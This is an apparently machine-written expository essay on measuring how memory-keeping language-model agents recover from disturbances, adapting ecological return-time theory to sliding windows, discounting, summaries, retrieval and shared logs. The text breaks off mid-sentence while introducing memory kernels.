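# Measuring recovery from shocks in language-model agents that remember

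## What does return time measure, and what does it assume?

Return time is how long a disturbed system takes to return close to its earlier state. Ecologists have used it for decades to compare how quickly food webs, lakes and forests recover from a drought or a burst of pollution. People who build groups of AI agents similarly want to know whether a group will recover from a disturbance, and how soon. However, these agents keep written records, and a record of a disturbance can keep affecting their behaviour after the disturbance has ended.

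Suppose twenty agents share a pot of money. In each round, every agent either pays into the pot or keeps its coins, and over the first fifty rounds about 90% of them pay in. For the next ten rounds, an experimenter forces some agents to keep everything and posts false reports about others. Cooperation falls to 40%. After round 60, the experimenter stops interfering, and the rules and payoffs are the same as in round 50. The return time is the number of rounds that then pass before cooperation is back near 90%, if it ever gets there.

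Each of the twenty is a language-model agent, which is a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) running inside a loop of ordinary software. The software describes the situation to the model, carries out the action the model writes, and feeds back the result. The model's context is the text it receives when it produces its next output. In the game, this might include the rules, the last few rounds and some messages from other agents. Apart from chance, the output depends only on the context and on the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An event that drops out of the context therefore has no further effect on the agent unless something brings it back.

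A memory store is a set of notes or records that one agent keeps outside its context and reads back later, such as a file with a line about agent 7 keeping its coins in round 54. A shared log is a record that many agents read and write, and it survives the replacement of any one of them. If the experimenter swaps agent 7 for a fresh copy, the copy can still read about rounds it never played. In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples or events in its context, with no change to its weights. An agent whose context shows ten rounds of others keeping their coins may start to keep its own. The effect lasts only as long as that text, or later text influenced by it, stays in the context.

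### Equilibrium and shock

An equilibrium is a state, or a steady pattern of fluctuation, that a system stays in when nothing disturbs it. The glossary in *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator* (van Nes and Scheffer, 2007) defines it more narrowly, as a point at which no variable changes. That definition suits differential equations but not a group of twenty agents whose outputs are partly random. Their cooperation may fluctuate between 85% and 95% indefinitely, in which case that range is their equilibrium.

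A shock is a disturbance with a definite start and end, after which outside conditions are as they were before. *Sustainability, Stability, and Resilience* (Ludwig, Walker and Holling, 1997) uses a floating raft to distinguish shocks from lasting changes in conditions. If someone puts a weight on the raft, it bobs for a while and then settles in a new position, because the weight has moved the equilibrium. People shifting about on board only disturb the raft, and it stays upright as long as they don't move too far or all at once. If the experimenter had permanently cut the reward for paying into the pot, that would have been like adding the weight, and we would be waiting for a return to 90% cooperation that the new conditions might no longer support.

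Return time is the time a system takes after a shock to come back within a stated distance of its earlier state. That distance must allow for the system's normal variation. If cooperation normally varies by five points either way, a tolerance of one point would count even an undisturbed group as not recovered.

### Exponential recovery

Let x be the displacement, which in the game is the number of percentage points by which cooperation falls short of 90%. The simplest assumption is that the displacement shrinks at a speed proportional to its own size:

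dx/dt = −kx

The constant k is the recovery rate. Dividing both sides by x and integrating from the end of the shock gives ln x(t) − ln x₀ = −kt, where x₀ is the displacement at that moment, and so

x(t) = x₀ e^(−kt)

At time 1/k the displacement is about 37% (e⁻¹) of its initial value, and at 3/k it is about 5% (e⁻³). If the twenty agents start 50 points short and k is 0.2 per round, they are about 18 points short after five rounds and 2.5 points short after fifteen.

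The inverse of the recovery rate, 1/k, is also a return time: the time the displacement takes to fall to 37% of its initial value, x₀. The time to come within any stated distance d of equilibrium is T = (1/k) ln(x₀/d). The ecologist Stuart Pimm, whose 1991 definition Ludwig and colleagues quote in their appendix, *Return times and resilience*, measured "how fast a variable that has been displaced from equilibrium returns to it". He proposed to estimate this by the time the displacement takes to decay to some fixed fraction of its initial value. The size of the shock doesn't affect that time, because x₀ cancels out, but it does affect the time to come within a fixed distance. At the same k, a shock of 25 points needs about 11.5 rounds to come within 2.5 points, and a shock of 50 points needs 15. Two experimenters can therefore report different return times for the same recovery rate because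 they chose different thresholds.

Plotting the logarithm of the displacement against time is a quick check on the whole scheme, because exponential recovery gives a straight line with slope −k. If the plot bends, or the displacement levels off above zero, the recovery needs a different description. The check requires a series of measurements. For a set of recovery measures that includes return time, the soil science paper *Defining and quantifying the resilience of responses to disturbance* recommends more than about twelve measurements, continued long enough to see the return.

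Most systems have more than one variable, so x becomes a list of displacements and a matrix A replaces −k, giving dx/dt = Ax. *Resilience, reactivity and variability* (Arnoldi, Loreau and Haegeman, 2015) explains that if the equilibrium is stable, almost every displacement eventually shrinks at the same rate, which depends only on A. The inverse of that rate is the usual characteristic return time. Displacements can behave differently early in the recovery. In the paper's example of two species that benefit each other, the long-run recovery rate is 0.5 per unit of time, yet some displacements initially grow at a rate of up to 0.3. *A potential role for rare species in ecosystem dynamics* also distinguishes the long-run rate, which is independent of the particular shock, from the early response, which depends on the shock's direction, meaning which variables it pushed and which way. An experiment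 that stops after a few rounds may therefore measure the direction of the shock more than the group's recovery rate.

### Speed of return and size of disturbance

Pimm called speed of return "resilience", but Holling (1973) had already used that word for the ability to absorb change and still persist. Holling called the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance "stability", and counted a system as more stable the faster it returned. His main example was the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada. It is very rare for long periods and then breaks out and kills the mature balsam fir, as it had done six times since the early 1700s. Its numbers are very unstable, but the forest community persists because the outbreaks favour the spruce and birch, which fir would otherwise crowd out, and the young fir grows back. His opposite example was the Great Lakes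 fisheries, which had steady conditions and steady stocks but little capacity to survive disruption by people.

More than twenty years later, *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) gave the two ideas separate names. Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance and speed of return near an equilibrium. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance that a system can absorb before it shifts to another regime. Ecological resilience depends on the domain of attraction, the set of states from which a system returns to a given equilibrium. A system can have high engineering resilience and low ecological resilience, like a raft that rights itself quickly from small tilts but capsizes at a moderate one.

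A system can recover faster from small shocks while becoming less able to survive large ones. In the African grasslands that Holling describes, bursts of heavy grazing by wild herds kept a balance between productive grasses and deep-rooted grasses that survive drought. Ranchers replaced the bursts with moderate, constant grazing. Output became steadier and at first higher, but the drought-resistant grasses lost ground, and woody shrubs could now take over after a drought that the old mixture would have survived. The ranchers could not have learned this from a short return time after small shocks. Nor could the experimenter with the twenty agents use one to tell whether a disruption of twenty rounds would end cooperation for good.

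Researchers have never settled on one meaning of "stability". Pimm (1984), in *The complexity and stability of ecosystems*, blamed contradictory findings about complex ecosystems partly on the word's many meanings. Proverbio, Katz and Giordano (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology*, found that some biologists still use "stability" for the rate of return, which overlaps with what engineers call resilience. Where the difference matters, it is safest to say "speed of return" or "size of disturbance survived".

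### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

Much of the interest in return time comes from a result that links it, near a tipping point, to the size of disturbance a system can survive. A tipping point is a value of the outside conditions at which an equilibrium loses its stability or disappears.

A simple model shows how return time can be linked to the size of shock a system can survive. Let the displacement x follow dx/dt = −x(a − x), with a greater than zero. The system has a stable equilibrium at x = 0 and an unstable one at x = a. Displacements below a shrink, and those above a keep growing. For small x the equation is nearly dx/dt = −ax, so a is both the recovery rate and the limit on the displacement the system can survive. If worsening conditions reduce a from 1 to 0.1, that limit falls to a tenth of its former value and the characteristic return time, 1/a, rises from 1 to 10. Timing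 the recovery from a small, harmless displacement therefore gives an idea of how near the threshold is without crossing it.

The slowing doesn't depend on this particular equation. Van Nes and Scheffer explain it by continuity. On one side of the threshold, the equilibrium attracts nearby states. At the threshold, it neither attracts nor repels them, so the recovery rate for small disturbances is zero. The rate must therefore decline towards zero over some range before the threshold. Van Nes and Scheffer credit Wissel (1984) with a mathematical proof for continuous differential equations. In the laboratory, *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* reports direct observation of the slowing in populations of budding yeast before they collapsed, and Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, demonstrated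 slower recovery from perturbations in another experiment.

Slow recovery alone, however, is weak evidence of a coming collapse. Van Nes and Scheffer note that recovery also slows before a system starts to cycle, and even near thresholds where it only becomes more sensitive to conditions. Fast recovery does not prove that a threshold is far away either. In the small model, one parameter sets both the recovery speed and the distance to the threshold, but in general the two can vary separately. In dx/dt = −kx(1 − x/a), for example, k sets the speed of recovery from small shocks and a sets the distance to the threshold, so recovery can be fast even when the threshold is close. Memory may also slow recovery, because old records can take time to lose their influence even when the group is far from any threshold.

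### What a single return time takes for granted

An experimenter who summarizes the twenty agents' recovery with one return time must assume that the earlier state still exists, that the measured variable is the whole state, that the response doesn't depend on when the shock comes, that the shock is small, and that it has ended. Ecologists have had trouble with each of these assumptions, even in systems that keep no written records.

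Return time assumes that the earlier state still exists. Holling observed that measures such as return time are the only possible ones if a system has a single stable state. If it has several, it may settle in a different one and never return, leaving no return time to measure. *Defining and quantifying the resilience of responses to disturbance* considers a milder case, in which one system comes back closer to its reference level while another settles sooner, but at a new equilibrium. There is no single answer to which recovered better. In the game, cooperation might level off at 75%. It could still be recovering very slowly, or the disruption could have changed the level at which it settles. The second possibility is a dependence on the past called hysteresis, which needs separate tests.

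Return time also assumes, less obviously, that the measured variable is the whole state. In dx/dt = −kx, the present value of x determines all its later values, so two groups with the same cooperation today must have the same prospects. Arnoldi and colleagues' two-species example shows how this fails when a variable goes unobserved. Suppose a shock displaces only the second species, by one unit, and the observer counts only the first. Solving their equations gives the displacement of the first species as 2.5(e^(−0.5t) − e^(−1.5t)). It is zero when the shock ends, climbs to about 0.96 after 1.1 units of time, and only then declines. The observer would have recorded an immediate recovery, or no shock at all. Agents with notes have many more places where a displacement can go unobserved. Cooperation can be back at 90% while the memory stores still list who kept their coins in round 54, and agents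 may act on those entries after a later quarrel. The full state is the observed behaviour together with everything stored that can affect later behaviour, so the observed behaviour can recover when the full state has not.

Even in a simple simulation, the effect of a shock can depend on when it occurs. *Predicting Ecosystem Response to Perturbation from Thermodynamic Criteria* (2008) describes a model ecosystem whose populations rise and fall in a regular cycle. Raising one population to 800 at time 8 million had only a small, passing effect, but the same change at time 13 million drove that population to extinction. One could account for this difference by counting the position in the cycle as part of the state, and because the cycle repeats, the experimenter can apply the shock again at the same point. A growing log does not repeat in this way. A group that meets its first disruption in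 round 5 has almost no history of cooperation on record, while the same group in round 500 has a long one.

The assumption of a small shock comes from the mathematics. Exponential recovery is an approximation that holds close to equilibrium, and Ludwig and colleagues warn in *Return times and resilience* against extending it to large disturbances. With the equation dx/dt = −kx(1 − x/a), the time to get from x₀ down to x₁ is

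T = (1/k) [ln(x₀/x₁) + ln((a − x₁)/(a − x₀))]

The first term is the exponential law, and the second grows without limit as x₀ approaches the edge at a. For a shock that reaches a tenth of the way to the edge, returning to 5% of the initial displacement takes 3.1/k, barely more than the exponential law predicts. It takes 3.7/k for a shock that reaches halfway, 5.3/k at nine tenths, and 7.6/k at 99%. After a shock beyond the edge, the system does not return. The system and k are the same in every case, so a long return time may reflect either a large shock or a slow system. A fall in cooperation from 90% to 40% may not be small enough for the exponential law to be a good approximation.

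The last assumption is that the shock has ended. If disturbances keep arriving, as Arnoldi and colleagues point out, the system settles into a lasting pattern of fluctuation around its equilibrium, and the experimenter should measure the size of those fluctuations instead. With agents it can be hard to say whether the disturbances have stopped. The experimenter posts no false reports after round 60, but the old ones stay in the shared log and the agents read them every round. If the log counts as part of the group's surroundings, the shock is still going on, whereas if it counts as part of the group, the shock is over and the full state has not returned. Ludwig and colleagues' raft has the same ambiguity, since one can treat its occupants either as a source of disturbance or as part of the system. The cooperation curve is the same however the log is classified, so the experimenter has to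 decide what belongs to the group before measuring return time.

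## How does a language-model agent carry a shock forward?

Because an agent's weights stay fixed, its past can affect it only through its context. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which agents given another agent's memory store and conversation behaved like that agent, even though they kept their own persona prompts. A shock's lasting effect therefore depends on what the agent's software records during the shock, what the agent reads afterwards, and what eventually removes the record or makes it unimportant.

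A toy example can compare the common memory designs. Suppose each round is either quiet (0) or disrupted (1), and an agent's displacement from normal behaviour equals the average of the events it remembers. The agent goes through 20 quiet rounds, then 10 disrupted ones, and every later round is quiet. The return time is the number of later rounds it takes for the displacement to fall to 0.05. Real models do not average events this neatly, but the shock and the rest of the agent are the same for every design, so any difference in recovery comes from the memory design.

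### Windows, full histories and discounting

With a sliding window, the software keeps the most recent rounds and drops the oldest as each new one arrives. The agent reads a word-for-word record of the shock until those rounds drop out. If the window covers 20 rounds, the toy agent's displacement is 0.5 when the shock ends. It stays at 0.5 for ten more rounds because the rounds leaving the window are from before the shock, so an experiment that stopped then would show no recovery. The disrupted rounds then leave one at a time, and the displacement falls linearly, reaching 0.05 after 19 rounds and zero after 20, counting from the end of the shock.

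A window need not be measured in rounds. Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, placed a hundred agents on a plane, where they played the Prisoner's Dilemma with whoever was nearby. In this game each player gains by defecting, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. An agent's prompt contained its last few encounters with each neighbour, up to three depending on the condition, and the software kept these even after the neighbour had moved away. A defection therefore stayed on file until newer meetings with the same opponent pushed it out. If two agents parted after a defection and met again 200 steps later, it was still the latest entry. (The number of encounters kept also changed how much the agents cooperated in the first place.)

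An agent with its full history reads everything since the start, so later events can dilute the shock but not remove it. By t quiet rounds after the shock, the toy agent remembers 10 disrupted rounds out of 30 + t, and the displacement reaches 0.05 when t is 170. More generally, if q quiet rounds precede a shock of L rounds, the return time is 19L − q, so each extra round of shock adds 19 rounds to the recovery and each earlier quiet round removes one. An early shock therefore takes longer to fade than a late one of the same length. If the same ten-round shock comes after 500 quiet rounds, the displacement never exceeds 0.02, and the agent has nothing to recover from.

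Under gradual discounting, an event's weight shrinks by a constant factor each round. A designer can program such a rule, and some models seem to discount old text without one. With a factor of 0.9, the displacement is 0.68 at the end of the shock, higher than with a window, because the latest rounds count most. It then shrinks by about a tenth per round and reaches 0.05 after about 25 rounds. Of the designs considered here, only this one recovers exponentially, at a rate of 0.105 per round (−ln 0.9).

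Finally, suppose the agent writes a note during the shock, such as a warning that others keep their coins, and the software puts this note in every later context. If the note counts for 0.2 of the total and a 20-round window supplies the rest, the displacement never falls below 0.2. This 0.2 is a residual displacement, the distance from the reference state left after recovery levels off.

| Toy design | End of shock | After 10 quiet rounds | After 20 | After 50 | After 170 | Rounds to reach 0.05 |
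|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-round window | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Discount of 0.9 per round | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.08 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | about 25 |
| Full history | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 170 |
| Window plus permanent note | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | never |

The window looks worse than the full history after ten rounds, but it has recovered completely after twenty. At round 20, the permanent note and a full history that recovers very slowly both stand at 0.20, so a measurement at that round can't distinguish them.

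### When the agent's own behaviour enters the record

So far every round after the shock has been quiet. But in the shared-pot game, an agent that keeps its coins because it has read about others doing so adds another case of this to its history. The agent itself is then producing records that resemble the shock after the shock has ended.

Let each new event in the full history equal b times the current displacement, where b lies between 0 and 1. If the average of n events is A, the new event brings the total from nA to nA + bA, so the next average is

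A × (n + b)/(n + 1) = A × [1 − (1 − b)/(n + 1)]

Repeating this step makes the displacement fall roughly as n^(−(1 − b)). With b = 0, it falls as 1/n, as it does with the plain full history. With b = 0.5, it falls as 1/√n, so the history must grow about 44-fold, from 30 rounds to more than 1,300, to bring the displacement from 0.33 to 0.05. The return time is then about 1,300 rounds, compared with 170 when b = 0. With b = 0.8, the return time is about 400,000 rounds. With b = 1, each new event equals the existing average, so the displacement stays at one third.

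The same feedback delays recovery much less when old events lose weight. With the discount of 0.9 and b = 0.5, the displacement shrinks by about 5% per round, instead of 10% without feedback, and the return time rises from 25 rounds to about 51. This is about double, compared with an almost eightfold increase for the full history.

There is some evidence of this kind of feedback in single agents. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models on a bandit task, which is a repeated choice between options that pay off at random. In one version, two options, X and Y, each paid about 25% of the time. Human players split their choices evenly, with a spread between players of 0.18. The models almost always started with X and, since X sometimes paid, tended to stay with it. At settings that remove most of the randomness from its output, Gemini-2.5 chose X 61%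 of the time, with a spread between runs of 0.44. The largest possible spread around that average is 0.49, so many runs must have stuck almost entirely to one option. Sticking to one option did not lower the models' expected payoff, since both were equally good, but the result shows how an arbitrary first choice can last, because an agent that keeps choosing X collects evidence only about X.

### How models weigh old evidence against new

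The toy agent follows a weighting rule that its designer chose. A real model needn't follow that rule, so researchers have tried to measure how it weights the text it receives.

In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. They gave each model a sequence of 100 observations, either rolls of a loaded die or numbers drawn from a bell curve. At observation 51, the die began to favour a different face, or the curve's mean moved from 2 to −2. At every step, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the next outcome with a Bayesian calculation that weakens the old belief before each update by raising it to a power γ, where a γ of 1 means perfect memory. For the die, this weakening amounts to multiplying all earlier counts by γ before adding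 the new roll.

The best-fitting γ was below 1 for every model on both tasks, and lower for the instruction-tuned versions, so these models discount old evidence. The fit was also good, with the mismatch between a model and its own best discounted calculation typically under 13% of the total error. But Zhang and colleagues compared discounting only with perfect memory, on sequences in which the old evidence had gone out of date. Their result doesn't show that the forgetting is exponential rather than, say, a soft-edged window.

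*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a single discount factor look less plausible. It measures how much weight models give an old belief, expressed as a number of new observations. Nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters read the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full sequence or as a count of heads and tails, and then saw 16 new tosses. An ideal observer would treat both versions as 64 tosses' worth of evidence. The models treated the full sequence as worth between 20 and 53 tosses and the count as worth between 9 and 151, depending on the model and the question. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest.

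These weights imply how long recovery takes. For an ideal observer, an old belief worth n observations loses about half its influence after n new ones. If the measured weights held over longer sequences, a summary of a shock would lose half its influence after 9 quiet observations in one case and 151 in another, even though the summary contained the same counts in both. One therefore cannot predict recovery from the length of the record alone.

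The layout of the new evidence also mattered. When Li and colleagues added the 16 new tosses to the end of the original line instead of starting a new one, three models hardly changed their predictions. Giving the new tosses as a count moved the models' estimates about twice as far as writing them out. The wording of old information mattered too. When the prompt told a model to assume a certain probability of heads, and the question asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses, no model revised the number. When the prompt attributed the probability to a source, five of six models revised it, and gave it as much weight as between 11 and 288 tosses. A designer therefore can't simply set the weight of a permanent note, such as the 0.2 in the toy example. The same note might never lose its influence if phrased as an instruction, but lose it in a dozen rounds if phrased as a report.

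Li and colleagues propose that a model estimates the amount of evidence afresh each time from the text in view, rather than keeping a running count. Two of their tests support this. Hiding the first 48 of 64 tosses from the later positions in Llama-3.1-8B left the belief with 0.29 of its weight, close to the quarter of the tosses that remained visible. When three of the models reasoned in writing before answering, they wrote down the counts, and 64 tosses then had a weight of 58 to 67, whether presented as a summary or as the full sequence. Among newer commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full sequence. A weight of 64 is correct for a coin that never changes, but for an agent recovering from a shock it implies the slow full-history curve, unless the agent also works out that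 the old evidence no longer applies.

Results are mixed on whether models notice such a change. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a player matches cards by an unstated rule, which changes without notice after enough correct matches. The models in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) typically reacted more strongly than people to both reward and punishment, which suggests faster adaptation. Models also reacted strongly to recent outcomes in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), where they chose between options repeatedly. After a rare outcome, people became more likely to switch, even if the outcome was a reason not to switch. None of the models did this, and instead they chose whichever option had just given the best result.

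*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained on records of human psychology experiments. Centaur chose between two options that paid off 80% and 20% of the time, and the experiment swapped those rates after 50 trials. In some runs, Centaur never moved away from the option that had become worse. Similarly, in the bandit experiments in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits*, models rarely checked the alternative again when one option was clearly better.

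The difference may come from the tasks. In card sorting, a player who keeps using the old rule learns immediately, on trial after trial, that it is wrong. In the bandit task, the old favourite still gives a reward now and then, and the player can learn about the other option only by trying it. An agent that has stopped contributing to the pot with certain partners is like the bandit player, because it may never find out that they would cooperate again.

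### Summaries and lessons

Long histories take a lot of compute to read, so many agents replace them with a written summary or lesson. A summary or lesson written during a shock records the writer's interpretation of it. The agent reads that interpretation in full each time, and its influence ends only if someone deletes or rewrites it, or if newer evidence in the context outweighs it.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much such notes lose. He built 56 small text games with hidden rules. An agent almost never wins these games without knowing the rules, and almost always wins when given a 300-character statement of them. One agent played eight lives in a game and kept its whole history. In a chain of eight agents, each played one life, and each after the first received only a 300-character note from the one before. The chain took eight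 lives to reach the level that the single agent reached in about four. Depending on the model, the notes lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent gained from its history.

Further versions of the chain showed that most of the loss came from summarizing earlier summaries. When each new agent received the complete record, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing the agent did no harm. When the agents still received 300-character notes, but each writer could consult the record of all earlier lives, the loss shrank by 70% to 82% in the games where it had been largest. Telling the writers to record evidence, or to keep a ledger of what was confirmed and ruled out, changed little.

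This loss can shorten or prolong a shock's influence. A chain of summaries may drop a brief disruption altogether, or it may keep a conclusion about the disruption but drop the evidence, so that a later reader cannot tell whether the conclusion still holds. In one of Liu's games, the notes in the chain filled up with guesses about what had ended a life, while the writers with access to the full record found the actual rule.

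A claim can also lose its hedges when it is stored. According to *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), software that extracts facts from conversations tends to turn tentative remarks into flat assertions. If a remark was once true and nobody stores the correction, the agent later gives the outdated answer with confidence. Suppose an agent in the game notes during the shock that agent 7 may be keeping its coins, perhaps because of a fault. After consolidation, the note reads "agent 7 keeps its coins", with no sign that this needs checking.

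An agent that acts on such a note can generate observations that seem to confirm it, which *Belief Memory* (2026) calls "self-reinforcing error". For example, an agent that withholds its coins because of the note about agent 7 may provoke agent 7 into withholding its own. This is the feedback b of the toy example, but it now operates through a written conclusion. The paper's remedy is to store several candidate conclusions with probabilities and update these as observations arrive.

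Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a less direct way for the same problem to arise. An agent acts on a mistaken rule, the software stores those actions, and the agent later derives a new rule from them that repeats the mistake. Deleting the first rule doesn't delete the stored actions. In most of the six logged settings they studied, rules with a harmful-looking ancestor were more likely to look harmful than rules without one. This evidence is weak because Wang and colleagues had no group sizes and could not rule out that hard tasks produced both the earlier and later harmful-looking rules.

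Their experiment on storing lessons is more convincing. Agents drew guidance from their past runs and used it for the current task. The software then either stored the guidance for later tasks or threw it away and kept only the runs. Throwing it away gave better results in all four comparisons. Llama-4-Scout succeeded in 54.7% of household tasks in a text simulation when the software discarded the guidance and in 26.7% when it stored it. The difference was smaller for Qwen3-Coder-Next, at 96.0% against 92.7%. So an agent may benefit from using a lesson once and still do worse if it keeps rereading it. This is encouraging for recovery, because a lesson the agent derives anew from the record can take into account the quiet rounds since the shock.

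### Retrieval by similarity

An agent can search its memory store for the records that most resemble its present situation, instead of reading all of them or only the latest. A shock then leaves a full record that the agent reads only when something similar comes up, so the shock can still influence the agent long afterward.

Suppose the toy agent stores every round but reads only the ten most similar to the present one. In the first quiet round after the shock, it retrieves ten quiet rounds, so its displacement is zero. Round 500 then resembles the disruption, so the agent retrieves its ten disrupted rounds and its displacement jumps to 1, higher than any value in the table. Judged by its behaviour, the agent recovered immediately, but its full state never recovered because the store still holds the disrupted rounds.

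Agents tend to repeat what they retrieve. Xiong, Lin and colleagues studied three agents in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025). One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one classified network attacks. Each looked up between one and four earlier cases for every new task. The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this "experience-following".

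The quality of the stored cases is very important. Starting from 100 correct records, the health-records agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly when its store stayed fixed. Its accuracy was 13.0% when it added every case it had handled, right or wrong, and 38.9% when it added only cases it had answered correctly. For the driving agent, the corresponding success rates were 40.5%, 32.5% and 50.9%. The network agent's rates varied much less, from 60% to 63%.

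To test whether stored errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same cases but replaced its stored answers with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and the stored errors were clearly the cause because only the content of the retrieved records had changed. When the agent had been adding cases with little or no selection, the gap between the real and corrected stores also widened over the run. A brief period of bad outputs can therefore lead to more bad outputs after its original cause has ended, as long as similar tasks keep arriving. Removing records that have led to poor results can help, provided that those results are judged reliably.

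### Shared logs

A shared log acts as a group's collective memory, but it can affect behaviour only if agents open it, and they may not.

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) tested this with groups of four agents in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*. Two of the four had complementary halves of one calculation. In one case, one agent could work out the number 39 and the other 34, but both had to report the product, 1,326. Each agent had a store for its own notes, and nobody told the agents that the others existed or that the store was shared. Both agents found the product in 49 of 50 runs with the shared store in one version of the software, and in 47 of 50 in another. They never did when they had private stores that looked exactly the same.

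The effect depended on one ordinary sentence in the prompt, which told the agents to check the workspace again before submitting. Without that sentence, the number of runs in which any GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50. The agents looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty, and never went back. A false report in a shared log may likewise have no effect for a long time, until a small change in the prompt leads the agents to open the log.

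An agent may also read an entry without following it. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks happened to save their results under the same name. One of them read back the other's 77, noted that it was wrong, and submitted its own correct answer, 52. It could check the number because it had everything it needed to calculate the answer. An agent that reads a report about round 54 usually can't check it this way.

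Deleting old entries from a shared log may not limit its influence, because agents can carry old material into new entries. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026), groups of three agents shared a store for 100 cycles, and each agent began every cycle with no memory of its own. The software garbled entries more and more as they aged and deleted them after about 16 cycles. Even so, names that the agents had made up stayed in use for 20 cycles or more, and a few for almost the whole run. The agents kept reading old material, summarizing it and saving it as new entries, which started at age zero.

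Jones and Hauert excluded names that turned up in more than one run, so the remaining names were not just the models' favourite words. But they had only ten runs and no comparison with a store that didn't decay, so they can't say whether the decay caused the rewriting. It is also unclear how well the finding carries over to shocks, because the agents were inventing stories and had no reason to drop a good name. A group that rewrites its log every day to keep it tidy could preserve an old accusation in the same way.

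How fast the entries fade is not enough to predict recovery for another reason, which Grassi (2026), in *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems*, works out in a mathematical model without language models. Two agents take actions x₁ and x₂, and a shared record S stores their past disagreement:

S(t+1) = (1 − γ)S(t) + β(x₁ − x₂)

Here γ is the share of the record that fades at each step, and β sets how strongly new disagreement enters it. (For Zhang and colleagues, γ measured retention instead.) If the agents agreed from now on, the record would shrink by the share γ at each step. But the record also influences the agents, and their response changes the record. As β approaches a critical value, the recovery time grows without limit, and beyond that value the equilibrium is no longer stable. A large share of the record can therefore fade at each step while the group still recovers slowly. Predicting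 the return time requires knowing how strongly the agents react to the record as well as how long its entries last.

### Remembering a shock and learning from it

An agent that still reacts to a shock may just be repeating what it did at the time, without having learned anything from it. Run and Ding (2026) survey research on agents that improve their decisions through their context while their weights stay fixed, in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. They stress that when conditions change, old context can be useful, out of date or misleading, and can become useful again if the earlier conditions return. So even an agent with a perfect record of past events must work out which parts of it apply now.

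Suppose two groups of twenty agents remember the disruption in the game with the pot, but have different notes about it. The first group, with the note "others keep their coins", may stay at 75% cooperation. The second, with the note "some reports are false, so check the payments before reacting", may return to 90%. A third group that has lost its records may also return to 90%, possibly in the same time. In a second disruption, the group without records would fall to 40% again, while the group that checks payments might fall only to 70%.

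The second disruption should differ from the first in its details, or the agents may cope by copying what they did before. Liu gave successive lives in his games the same rules but different layouts and starting values, and replaying the winning moves from one life in another succeeded at most 5% of the time. Better play therefore had to come from knowledge of the rules. In the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, by contrast, an agent that repeats a correct earlier answer scores as well as one that understands why it was correct.

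The content of an agent's memory can matter more than whether it has any. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-Coder-Next on 30 tasks in a simulated set of phone apps, giving it ready-made rules that were right, ready-made rules that were wrong, or no rules. It solved 40% of the tasks with the right rules, 20% with the wrong ones and 23% with none. The difference between wrong rules and no rules is only about one task, so only the benefit of the right rules is noticeable in such a small test.

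A group can also have a good reason not to return to its old level of cooperation if it has learned from the shock. If disruptions are likely to recur, agents that keep checking payments may hold back a few coins they would once have paid in, and cooperation may settle at 87% instead of 90%. If the experimenter counts every lasting change from the old level as damage, this group will rank below one that has forgotten the shock and is just as vulnerable as before.

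## How does dependence on the past change recovery?

The exponential law fails for agents whose records differ, because it bases predictions of their future on present behaviour alone. The usual remedy is to describe the system by its full state, including whatever it has stored.

Suppose each agent reads a window of the last 20 rounds. Apart from chance, the window determines the next round, and therefore the next window, so everything earlier can be ignored. Grassi treats agents with a shared record in the same way. If x is the agents' actions and S is the record, a fixed rule determines the next pair (x, S) from the current pair alone, even though the actions considered without the record also depend on earlier steps.

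When agents remember only a window of recent rounds, their full state returns to what it was before the shock after 20 normal rounds. If they keep the full history, that state never returns, even if cooperation does, because the record of the shock remains and the history keeps growing.

Kuehn, Lux and Neamţu (2021), in *Warning signs for non-Markovian bifurcations*, point out that a model that tracks only a few variables of a large system often needs terms that sum over their past values. An observer who records only the agents' cooperation may need such terms, but recording their notes as well removes the need.

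Khalighi, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Memory reshapes stability landscapes*, show how to test whether a measured variable is the full state. They simulated a population growing on a grid, where individuals next to an obstacle got stuck for five steps. They restarted the simulation 300 times from its exact configuration at step 35, and 300 times with the same number of individuals placed at random and none stuck. They measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of population size, where 1 means no overlap. Without obstacles, the gap fell from 0.96 after 25 steps to 0.11 after 265. With obstacles, it fell only from 1.0 to 0.7 over the same period, so population size alone was a poor predictor of later population size. An experimenter could likewise restart a group of agents at 90% cooperation, once with its own notes and once with those of an undisturbed group.

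### Memory kernels

A memory kernel is a function k(s) that gives the weight of what happened s time units ago. Adding one to the exponential law gives

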